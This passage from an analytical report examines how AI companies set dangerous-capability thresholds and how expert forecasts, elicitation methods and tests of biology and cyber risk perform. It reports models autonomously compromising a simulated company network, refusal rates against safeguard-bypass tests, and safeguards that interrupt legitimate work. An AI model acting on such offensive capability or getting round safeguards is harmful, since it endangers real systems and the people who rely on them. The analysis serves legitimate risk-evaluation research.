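Setting these thresholds takes expert judgement at every step. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, and someone has to judge which dangers meet those criteria. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and sets the threshold at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need. If the experts overlook a path, they will leave out the capabilities it requires, much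 as FrontierMath's ratings didn't cover the shortcuts that models found.

The companies state the resulting thresholds in words rather than as scores. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one for AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Google's applies to a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's, in the April 2025 wording quoted in the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats.

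The companies also measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. For a separate threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and not another's. Active Site's laboratory trial compared novices who had AI with novices who had the internet of 2025, which may be a harder baseline to beat than the one OpenAI describes.

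Anthropic and Google describe their biology thresholds with words like "significantly" and "meaningful" but give no cut score, so that choice still has to be made. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because such tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its most accurate tests change often. Google sets "alert thresholds" below the real ones, using test results and expert assessments, and acknowledges that its risk assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

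Experts who form an overall view of whether a model has crossed a threshold, instead of applying a fixed pass mark, can take new evidence into account. But they can also move the threshold after seeing the result, and outsiders will struggle to tell which they have done.

Exam boards can also correct a badly set threshold more easily than AI developers can. If a board passes too many weak candidates, employers will probably notice within a few years, and the board can raise the pass mark. A developer might learn that its threshold was too high only after a catastrophe, and might never learn that it was too low.

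The safeguards attached to a threshold can be expensive. At the biology threshold quoted above, Anthropic plans to use automated filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. Its original policy went further by promising to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research non-profit. The current policy separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. GovAI also notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so a badly placed threshold can now affect more than one company.

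### What a virologist's score can anchor

The best-known expert baseline in biology comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. The test has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

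The specialists' score of 22.1% can't be the minimum needed to do the work, because they work successfully as virologists despite getting almost four out of five questions wrong. In a laboratory they can presumably ask colleagues, look at the experiment itself and try again. Beating them on the test therefore doesn't show that a model can replace them, even if a developer sets the cut score at 22.1% on the reasoning that a model above it gives better advice than a typical specialist.

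The baseline also depends on which experts take the test and how the organisers combine their scores. Developers could use the average specialist or the best of several teams, and a model might pass the average years before it passes the best team. On SecureBio's newer Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, 31% is above the median expert's score, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Only one percentage point separated the five leading models. The report gives the full Virology Capabilities Test as 279 questions and uses only the 107 that don't require images. A text-only score from late 2026 is therefore not directly comparable with the original 22.1%.

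### What biosecurity experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that is the most direct evidence about expert judgement and biological thresholds. The institute recruited 46 experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, an engineering biology consortium, biosecurity workshops and think tanks, along with 22 generalists who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

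Every participant estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it under thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached some level of ability by early 2026, and under scenarios with added safeguards. These are the experts' median answers.

| Scenario | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
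| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards | 0.4% |

A constant yearly risk of 0.3% would add up to about 3% over a decade, and one of 1.5% would add up to about 14%. The generalists gave similar figures.

The institute also asked when AI would reach these levels. The median respondent thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then compared o3 with five teams of virologists and found that, as of April 2025, it already matched the best team. AI had probably also reached a second level in the study, strong performance on long written questions about biological risk.

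A developer that had relied on the median forecast would have scheduled its safeguards at least five years too late. Most of the missed forecasts of AI test scores erred in the same direction, but here the respondents had said in advance that the result would multiply the risk by five.

The fivefold increase is harder to assess. Experts who thought the result unlikely before 2030 may have assumed that if it happened by early 2026, AI would also be much more capable in general. In that case, their 1.5% estimate applies to that whole scenario rather than to the test score alone. When o3 reached the score and little else had changed, they could reasonably have concluded that the result was less alarming than they had thought.

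In the table, the median risk is slightly higher for a troubleshooting test than for enabling half of non-experts to make a virus. This is odd, because the latter is a dangerous ability in itself, while the test is only a proxy for such abilities. The difference is small and the medians are uncertain, but the experts seem to have treated the proxy as about as serious as the ability.

In a later survey about Active Site's trial, by Parry and colleagues, respondents expected that the risk of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future repeat of the trial showed a fivefold uplift. That is a much smaller increase than in the earlier survey, even though such a result would be direct evidence that AI helps people in a laboratory. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the surveys had different respondents and those in the later one may already have included AI's high test scores in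 their starting estimates.

The most encouraging answers concerned safeguards. The experts thought the risk would fall from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the added risk, if AI companies kept their models closed and prevented users from bypassing restrictions, and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders. But this forecast comes from the same people who misjudged the timing. AI companies also can't do the DNA and RNA screening themselves.

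### Turning a score into a yearly risk

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, breaks the jump from a capability to a risk into smaller estimates. The report covers one scenario, in which an individual or very small group causes an epidemic. Leaving out differences between groups of people, the central calculation is

yearly risk = people able to do it × share who would try × chance that it spreads

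Multiplying the result by the likely number of deaths gives the expected deaths per year. The numbers come from historical cases, comparisons with other rare events, interviews and forecasting surveys.

Righetti sets a threshold where AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza-like virus and also helps people with planning. A randomised trial would measure how many more graduates succeed, and an expert panel would judge the plans. If AI meets both conditions, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises about 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The estimated yearly risk rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, mainly because most of the additional people are in groups Righetti considers less likely to try.

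The uncertainty in each estimate is larger than the estimated effect of AI. The 90% range runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without the added AI help and from 0.15% to 13% with it, so the high end of the first range is above the central estimate of the second. The sevenfold ratio is more robust than either risk estimate. If Righetti has overestimated the share of people who would try by a factor of three, both estimates are three times too high, and AI still multiplies the risk by seven. But a developer that promises safeguards once harm would exceed a fixed level also needs the absolute risks.

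Righetti estimates that crossing the threshold adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year and values them at roughly $100 billion, the level at which OpenAI's framework classes harm as severe. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, a ratio similar to Righetti's, but their median for expected deaths rose by only 6,000. At the same value per death, that is about $50 billion, which would put the same AI below the level for severe harm.

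Righetti's sevenfold increase and the reviewers' sixfold increase are close to the fivefold increase in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the institute helped run a survey for Righetti's report, and biosecurity is a small field where people who have read the same papers can easily make the same mistake.

In a 2025 pilot study for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, Murray and colleagues gave cybersecurity experts information from the Cybench test and asked them to turn it into probabilities for a risk model of cyberattacks. Such estimates quickly become outdated, and Cybench scores rose so quickly that year that the test had little room left to distinguish a worrying model from a much more worrying one.

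### When experts expect too little

The AI Digest's survey for 2025 also covered thresholds. Respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own danger rating in four areas during the year. Epoch AI reports the median forecasts and the results.

| Area | Change in rating | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% | yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | medium to high | 30% | yes |
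| Autonomy | low to medium | 65% | yes |
| Persuasion | medium to high | 40% | no result |

For the three areas with results, the forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about what giving each a 50% chance would score. Three questions are far too few to judge the respondents, who mostly came from AI rather than biology or security. But their worst forecast was in the area where the possible harm is perhaps most severe.

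Many respondents doubted that AI could help to develop a truly novel threat, and Epoch AI's reviewer thinks they were right. However, a model could also meet OpenAI's threshold by meaningfully helping people with only basic training, and the reviewer judged that GPT-5.2 seemed to have done so. That judgement concerns the model's rating and does not measure harm. The novices in Active Site's trial gained little from mid-2025 AI, so someone who gave 30% could have been fairly accurate about how much that AI helped in the laboratory and still wrong about the rating.

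The scale also changed during the year. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* reduced the levels to two, High and Critical, and moved persuasion out of the framework, so the persuasion question has no result. Forecasters therefore had to predict OpenAI's decisions about its own rules as well as AI progress.

The Critical level for cybersecurity came into use before the framework was ready for it. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a model at that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra had.

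*Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. On one set of tests designed to get around restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release. The threshold worked in that it prompted a delay, but OpenAI was still building some of the safeguards after it had the model.

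The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) misjudged how long one of its own tests would last. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier simulations, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model had first completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network in April.

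Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs it completed, at $429. Henry de Zoete, who heads the institute, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Few people could have been better placed to judge the test's difficulty than the team that had built the network and tested the previous models.

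The institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating. But the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could do to a real company, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended.

Specialists can still disagree about whether a model meets the rating. One of OpenAI's two alternative conditions is that a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. OpenAI cites expert-led tests in which Astra broke through the protections of a hardened browser and operating system. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, also concludes in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reports no successful attacks against "fully hardened targets". Both findings can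 be correct because the targets differed. Whether the findings satisfy this condition depends largely on what "hardened" means.

### When experts read too much into a score

If experts overestimate what a test score means in practice, a developer will add safeguards too early. Virology in 2025 looks like a partial example. AI beat virologists on a written test, and biosecurity specialists associated that result with five times the risk, but Active Site's trial then found no clear benefit for novices. After learning the trial's result, most forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028.

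Anthropic has withdrawn one threshold for being too cautious. Its first policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and operate independently. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for those safeguards, and made it a reason for further testing instead. It said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats.

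That is a sensible way to begin, but every correction makes the next threshold easier to dismiss. Anthropic's rule for automated AI research has changed at least twice in 2026, and the company admits that the idea behind it "has proven difficult to operationalize". A reader who sees only the changes can't easily tell whether a company changed a threshold because it learned something or because it was about to cross it.

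Early safeguards can also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI expected Astra's protections to cause more friction than it ultimately wants, and warned that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defending computer systems. If this happened repeatedly with models that posed little danger, users would have good reason to object to the next set of safeguards, even when the danger was real.

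In biology, the experts made two errors that partly offset each other. AI reached the test score years earlier than they expected, but the score seems to indicate less added risk than they thought. A developer that corrected only the date would have concluded that the risk had already risen fivefold, which might have been less accurate than making no correction.

### Ruling danger out and showing that it is present

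A developer can avoid some of these mistakes by being clear about whether a test is better at ruling danger out or at showing that it is present. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would almost certainly pass a test of basic knowledge, but so would many harmless ones. A realistic trial is much harder to pass, and even a dangerous model might fail it. If we invent pass rates for both tests, the chance of danger changes as follows.

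| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic knowledge | 99% | 60% | 29% | 0.6% |
| Realistic trial | 50% | 1% | 93% | 11% |

Failing the knowledge test nearly rules out danger, but passing it is only weak evidence of danger. Passing the realistic trial is strong evidence of danger, but a model that fails it still has an 11% chance of being dangerous. Experts would have to estimate how often dangerous models pass each test, since nobody has a collection of known dangerous models to test.

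The Virology Capabilities Test is mainly useful for ruling out danger, since a model that couldn't answer laboratory questions at all would be unlikely to help a novice much. Once models do better than specialists, the test can no longer rule out danger, and it still can't show that a novice would succeed with a model's help. Zero Energy comes closer to showing danger, because the models broke into a protected network. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures there don't prove that it is safe, and Active Site's trial doesn't rule out a substantial uplift.

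As AI improves, tests that can rule out danger become less useful. If 95% of harmless models passed the knowledge test, a pass would raise the chance of danger only from 20% to 21%. The developer would then have to run slower and more expensive trials or rely more on expert opinion. OpenAI announced in August that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, then moved from that inconclusive evidence to a positive finding weeks later.

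A developer also has to decide what to do when it is unclear whether a model has reached a threshold. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or if the stronger safeguards were in place. This rule makes uncertainty a reason for precautions. Experts don't have to identify exactly where a model becomes dangerous, but somebody still has to decide what counts as far enough away.

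A model's failure on a test can rule out danger only if the testers tried hard enough to make it succeed. Google warns that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it puts into assessing the risk. The setup alone can greatly affect the result, as it did on First Proof's Problem 5. An expert setting a cut score therefore has to consider what a determined user could get from the model as well as what it did in the test.

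### Why some expert judgement is unavoidable

The obvious objection to this criticism is that there is no alternative to expert judgement. Large deliberate epidemics are too rare for anyone to calculate their frequency from past cases. Righetti quotes an earlier description of expert judgement as "the main source for reducing epistemic uncertainty" (uncertainty from a lack of knowledge) about terrorism.

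The figures from the 2025 study show how little experience can help in choosing between risk estimates. The chance of a decade without a human-caused epidemic is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%, so such a decade would barely favour the lower estimate. Favouring it by ten to one would take about 190 years without an epidemic, and the AI would have changed long before then.

This shows that somebody must make a judgement, but not that the judgement will be accurate. Righetti notes that experts using similar models have reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism. In a 2005 survey, specialists put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Whatever happened afterwards, one such forecast isn't enough to tell whether the specialists were calibrated.

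The objection also applies to only part of the process. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that finding out whether AI increases biological risk requires a sound account of how it could do so and a robust method of testing that account. Specialists have to supply much of the account, including who might attempt an attack and what currently stops them, and some errors in those judgements are unavoidable. But developers can measure a model's score, the specialists' score on the same questions, and how much novices gain from using the model in a trial, so asking experts to guess these results adds errors that could be avoided.

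Rough estimates may be enough for some decisions. If the harm would cost a hundred times as much as the safeguards that would prevent it, the safeguards are worth having whenever the chance of needing them exceeds 1%. Experts who disagree about whether that chance is 5% or 30% can still agree on what to do. They can't settle the matter if their estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, and Righetti's 90% range for the yearly risk with AI is nearly that wide. The decision then depends on how cautious a developer or government wants to be, which is a policy question that expertise in virology or computer security can't answer.

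## Which ways of asking experts give better estimates?

When developers and exam boards have to rely on expert judgement, showing experts real results and averaging several people's estimates both seem to improve the estimates. Asking which of two problems is harder may also help, though the evidence from human judges is thin. Averaging and discussion can't correct an error that all the experts share. Researchers have hardly tried any of these methods on predictions of which problems an AI will solve.

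### Showing experts real results

In *The difference between estimated and perceived item difficulty*, Sayın and Bulut (2024) gave experts feedback on how they judged the difficulty of items from a Turkish language test for entry to high school. First, 32 teachers, professors and test developers rated six items on a five-point scale. The researchers kept the 24 who rated at least three correctly and interviewed each one online, comparing what that person had paid attention to with students' actual results. The 24 then rated 34 new items, and their ratings correlated at .41 with the items' actual difficulty.

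Sayın and Bulut conclude that feedback can help, but they had no comparison group that went without it. The earlier figure also comes from only six items, too few to be useful, and dropping the eight weakest raters would probably have raised the average anyway. Before the feedback, the experts rated items with visual content as harder, although visual content made no difference to students. They stopped doing this afterwards but continued to rate long items as harder, which was also wrong. Other studies that Sayın and Bulut review found larger gains. In one, on an Israeli university entrance test, the correlation rose from .24 to .82.

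In standard setting, judges usually see results for the same items they are rating, so they can improve their estimates just by copying the results. Clauser and colleagues gave judges real data for some items and altered data for others, and the judges changed their estimates substantially either way. In *The Impact of Process Instructions on Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data*, Mee, Clauser and Margolis (2013) warned three panels that some of the data were wrong but didn't say which. Those judges relied on the data less, but they seemed to move about as far towards false figures as towards true ones. Judges with a good independent sense of difficulty should have moved less towards the false figures.

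Judges who see candidates' results can also copy the order of item difficulty without correcting the overall level of their estimates. In *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings*, Novaković (2008) had seven judges estimate how borderline candidates would do on two tests for fitness instructors. After discussing the first test, the judges ranked its items slightly less accurately, and the correlation fell from .23 to .19. For the second test they also saw candidates' results, and the correlation rose from .60 to .79. But their pass mark fell only from 20 to 19, still above the borderline candidates' average of 17.6.

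Showing experts a model's results is only useful if it improves their predictions for problems the model hasn't tried yet, because a forecaster could read the results directly. Vafa and colleagues found that seeing one AI answer usually didn't change people's predictions for another question. A specialist who studied fifty answers in their own field might learn much more, but nobody seems to have tested this.

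### Comparing problems in pairs

In comparative judgement, experts decide which of two items is harder, or put a few items in order, instead of estimating a number for each. Researchers usually turn the choices into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item i a position b_i so that

P(i judged harder than j) = exp(b_i) / (exp(b_i) + exp(b_j))

A computer finds the positions that best fit all the choices. Suppose judges call problem B harder than A 80% of the time, and C harder than B 80% of the time. Those are odds of 4 to 1, so each gap on the scale is ln 4, or about 1.39. That puts C 2.77 above A, which means odds of 16 to 1. The model therefore predicts that judges would call C harder than A 94% of the time, even if nobody compared the two. Judges don't have to compare every pair, which for 60 items would take 1,770 comparisons.

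Benton warns that these positions reflect what judges think, not how often students succeed. Every judge may agree that 17 + 8 is harder than 17 + 1, which would put the two sums far apart on the scale even if nearly all students get both right.

In *Estimating Item Difficulty With Comparative Judgments* (2014), Attali, Saldivia and colleagues had judges from different backgrounds rank SAT mathematics items in sets of seven. Benton reports that the median correlation with real difficulty was .795 across 825 sets, each ranked by one judge. Attali and colleagues argue that comparisons are more accurate than separate ratings, which had mostly given disappointing results in earlier studies. But those studies used different items and judges, and the SAT items varied widely in difficulty, which raises the correlation.

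Benton tested whether comparisons are accurate enough to keep exam standards constant from year to year, and concluded that they are not. For the GCSE mathematics papers, comparisons were hardly more informative than assuming that papers written to the same specification are equally hard. Benton suggests that an exam board that used comparisons to set grade boundaries might pay a lot only to find that the boundaries should stay the same.

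In *Estimating Item Difficulty with Large Language Models as Experts*, Kolesnikova, Fedyanin and colleagues (2026) know of no study that collected human judges' rankings and numerical estimates of difficulty independently and scored both in the same way. In the closest one they describe, individual judges' rankings correlated with real difficulty at .52 to .84, and their numerical estimates at .40 to .85. The judges ranked the items before estimating, so the ranking may have improved the estimates.

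Kolesnikova and colleagues tested comparisons against separate ratings by having three language models judge the difficulty of 360 primary-school mathematics problems. In the simplest setup, the average correlation was .73 for comparisons and .49 for separate ratings. The correlations were closer, at .72 and .67, when the researchers gave the models two examples with known difficulty and used the probabilities the models assigned to each possible answer instead of only the answer they gave.

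*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) also found comparisons more accurate than ratings when models that anyone can download judged items from two medical licensing exams. The best combinations of comparisons and other signals reached .45 and .49. But Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, did about as well by rating each item once. Comparisons may therefore help most when the judge is weak or has little sense of the scale. If so, a specialist who knows the test-takers well would gain less from them.

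In all of these studies, experts predict how difficult problems are for people. The same procedure would work for AI if the experts judged which of two problems a named model is more likely to fail. If they judge which problem is harder for people, they will get an accurate scale of difficulty for people rather than for the model.

### Fixing the level with anchor items

Pairwise comparisons alone can't show how many problems an AI will solve, because adding 5 to every position on a Bradley–Terry scale changes none of the predicted choices. To estimate that number, the organisers need to mix in anchor items, whose difficulty is already known.

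Suppose a model solves an anchor at position 0 in 90% of attempts and an anchor at position 2 in 30%. The log odds of success are 2.20 and −0.85. An untried problem at position 1 is halfway between the anchors, so its estimated log odds are 0.67, or a 66% chance of success. The two anchors determine both the overall level and how much the log odds change with each step on the scale.

In practice, an organiser would need many more than two anchors. Benton found that GCSE items with the same judged difficulty typically differed by about 20 percentage points in how well students did, so any single anchor could be far off. The anchors also have to resemble the new items. Benton cites a case in which judges rated two assessment agencies' items as equally difficult, but one agency's items were systematically harder. Physics textbook problems could be poor anchors for research problems for the same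 reason.

Organisers would have to rerun the anchors for every new model. Once a model solves all of them, organisers can tell only that its level is above the top of the scale.

The evidence that anchors help human judges is mixed. Kolesnikova and colleagues describe a study in which judges who knew the real difficulty of 30 out of 150 items did no better than the others. In a larger follow-up, the pooled estimates of informed judges correlated with real difficulty at .85 to .87, compared with .80 to .84 for the rest. These figures probably understate the benefit, because a correlation doesn't measure whether estimates are too high or too low overall.

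### Averaging several experts

The best expert is hard to identify in advance. More confident people are no more accurate on average, according to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, which recommends combining several people's judgements instead. This helps less when those people make the same mistakes.

Suppose each judge's error has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The average of k judges then has an error variance of

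σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The first part, σ²ρ, is the error the judges share, and adding judges does not reduce it. The second part comes from the judges' individual errors and shrinks as k grows. With σ = 0.2, the typical error of the average is as follows.

| Judges | No shared error (ρ = 0) | Half shared (ρ = 0.5) | Mostly shared (ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
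| 10 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

When judges share half the variance in their errors, ten judges reduce the error from 0.20 to about 0.15, and adding more can't bring it below 0.14. Two judges with fully independent errors would do as well as an unlimited number of these judges, and three whose errors had a correlation of only 0.2 would do slightly better. Finding a different sort of expert can therefore help more than recruiting another fifty of the same sort.

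Averaging more experts' estimates doesn't correct an error they share. Suppose experts in a field give a model a 50% chance, on average, of solving each problem in a set, and it then solves 80% of them. Ten of the experts might average 47% or 54%. A thousand would average almost exactly 50%, as would any other thousand, and that agreement would make the figure look trustworthy. Something like this seems to have happened in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Averaging worked much better in the AI Digest's forecast for FrontierMath, where errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

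### Estimating, discussing and estimating again

Experts can also learn from one another before anyone averages their answers. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, each expert independently gives an estimate and reasons. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates, usually over several rounds. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), three rounds usually take three to four months. A new AI model may well come out in that time.

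The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a shorter variant. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts compare and discuss their answers, then make a second estimate privately. They don't have to agree, and the organisers combine the final estimates with a formula. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adapts the protocol for AI and takes the median after the first round to limit the influence of extreme answers. The protocol can take experts a lot of work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) required 50 sets of estimates from each expert for a single ransomware scenario.

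The protocol has a fairly good record outside AI. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites early studies in which it did well compared with prediction markets, and the protocol's developers report in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* that it has helped experts predict which research findings will replicate. Discussion has a weaker record when experts estimate the difficulty of exam items. It didn't help Novaković's judges until they also saw data, and it brought Bejar's test developers into close agreement without making them very accurate. One plausible reason is that discussion helps when people know different things, whereas judges looking at the same exam item mostly have the same information.

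Discussion can also create shared errors. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the SaferAI pilot, in which two separate groups of cybersecurity experts used the IDEA protocol. They estimated how likely criminals were to create working malware with an AI's help, given the hardest security puzzle the AI could solve. For a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the three remaining members of one group started at 40%, 55% and 60% and ended at 55%, 60% and 60%. The two remaining members of the other group started at 32% and 35%, and both ended at 33%. Discussion reduced the disagreement within each group but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 points to 25.

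The first group thought such an AI would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought the puzzles were too unlike real malware to mean much. If everyone had sat in one group, the organisers might have seen only one of these arguments win. But the discussions helped find ambiguities. Participants asked whether the AI could solve the puzzle once or consistently, and Murray and colleagues later excluded two people who had misunderstood the question. Nobody can check which group was closer to the truth, because the malware scenario is hypothetical.

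Lorenz and Fritz tested predictions about AI against real results, but they used language models in place of human experts. Panels of five models, each with a different expert role, estimated AI agents' scores on three cybersecurity tests, using other agents' scores as evidence. Panels built on the two leading models were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the other agents' average score would have been off by 12 to 20 points.

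These panels answered once, without discussion, so their results aren't evidence for the Delphi procedure. They also didn't predict individual problems. On one test, their largest errors came when an agent was better than any they had seen, which is the case that matters most in forecasting new models.

### Weighting experts by their record

The risk analyst Roger Cooke devised a method for giving more weight to more accurate experts. The experts first answer test questions whose answers only the organisers know. For each question, they give three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The method scores each expert on calibration, meaning how well these percentages match the results, and on how narrow their ranges are, so nobody can do well by giving very wide ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration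 is too poor.

Suppose one expert scores 0.4 for calibration and 1 for narrowness, and another scores 0.05 and 2. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.4 and 0.1, so the first expert gets 80% of the weight. If the first gives an AI a 60% chance of solving a problem and the second gives it 20%, the combined forecast is 52%, compared with 40% for a simple average.

The weights depend on the test questions, and with only ten questions, luck can easily give the wrong expert more weight. A perfectly calibrated expert has about a 7% chance of three or more answers falling outside their 90% ranges. An overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time has about a 17% chance of two or fewer misses.

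Experts differ enough to make weighting their estimates attractive. In the Turkish study by Güler and colleagues, the best judge's correlation was almost three times the worst judge's. Sayın and Bulut used a crude form of weighting when they selected 24 of 32 experts. But Murray and colleagues took a plain average, and Lorenz and Fritz used an equal-weight version of Cooke's method even when they repeated a study of sea-level rise.

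To weight experts on AI, the organisers could ask them to predict AI test results that nobody has published yet. The questions would have to match the prediction the organisers want, since experts in 2025 underestimated test scores but overestimated what novices would achieve in a laboratory. An expert who earned a large weight by predicting test scores might not have deserved it for predictions about the laboratory. If all the experts are too pessimistic, the combined forecast will be too, whatever the weights.

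### Practice with scores

Experts can also use test questions for training. They give a probability that the AI will solve each problem, see whether it did, get a Brier score and try again with new problems. Carlini's GPT-4 game is similar, but it doesn't show whether experts improve.

The evidence from exams on whether training improves experts' estimates is encouraging but mixed. Sayın and Bulut describe a study in which specialists who write the American law school admission test gave estimates that were off by about 11 to 13 percentage points after long training. But Bejar's long training sessions had disappointing results.

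Practice can at least reveal whether an expert is too optimistic or pessimistic overall. The estimate of this bias has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points with 25 problems and up to 5 with 100, assuming that successes on different problems are independent. If the problems come from one narrow topic, their results are probably correlated, which makes the error larger. The practice also has to use a recent model, because a specialist who practiced predicting GPT-4's results would have learned to be pessimistic about many problems that newer models can solve.

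### Pairing specialists with people who know AI

A specialist knows what a problem requires but may not have followed what recent models can do. An AI researcher knows the models but may not know what the problem requires. An experienced forecaster may know little about either but be better at turning reasons into probabilities. If their errors come from different gaps in knowledge or skill, a mixed panel should have a lower ρ than a panel of specialists.

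Lorenz and Fritz's experiment gives some indirect support for including people who know AI. When the researchers hid which AI agents they were asking about, their panels' predictions became nearly useless, even with a description of the test. Most of the improvement came from revealing the agents' identities. But the panels were predicting total scores. Predicting which of two chemistry problems a model will fail presumably requires more knowledge of the chemistry.

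Combining forecasters with different backgrounds doesn't guarantee that they will make different errors. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists spent months trying to persuade one another, and both groups still underestimated AI progress. The participants came from different professions, but apparently too few of them expected rapid progress.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Groups of mathematicians, AI researchers and forecasters, and some mixed groups, could predict which of 100 unpublished problems a new model will solve, first separately and then after discussion. No such trial seems to have been published, so the case for mixed panels on these questions rests mainly on the mathematical argument that averaging removes less error when panel members make the same mistakes.

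## When do test runs, models or trends beat expert estimates?

For many questions about AI, running the AI is simpler than questioning experts more carefully. Ten attempts by a current model usually give a better estimate of its chance of solving a problem than a specialist does. Statistical methods can extend these results to new problems and, less reliably, to later models. Experts still have to judge whether the problems are sound and represent the real task, and they are often the only source of estimates where no results exist.

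| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Running a current model | Problems, a way to grade answers, a budget | Problems it never solves; models that don't exist yet |
| Predicting from a problem's features | The model's results on many other problems | Unfamiliar kinds of problem |
| Asking an AI how hard a problem is | Only the problem | Most problems other than the very hardest |
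| Fitting one ability scale to many models | Overlapping test results | Models with uneven strengths |
| Extending a trend | Comparable results over time | Changes of pace; tests near their maximum |

### A handful of test runs

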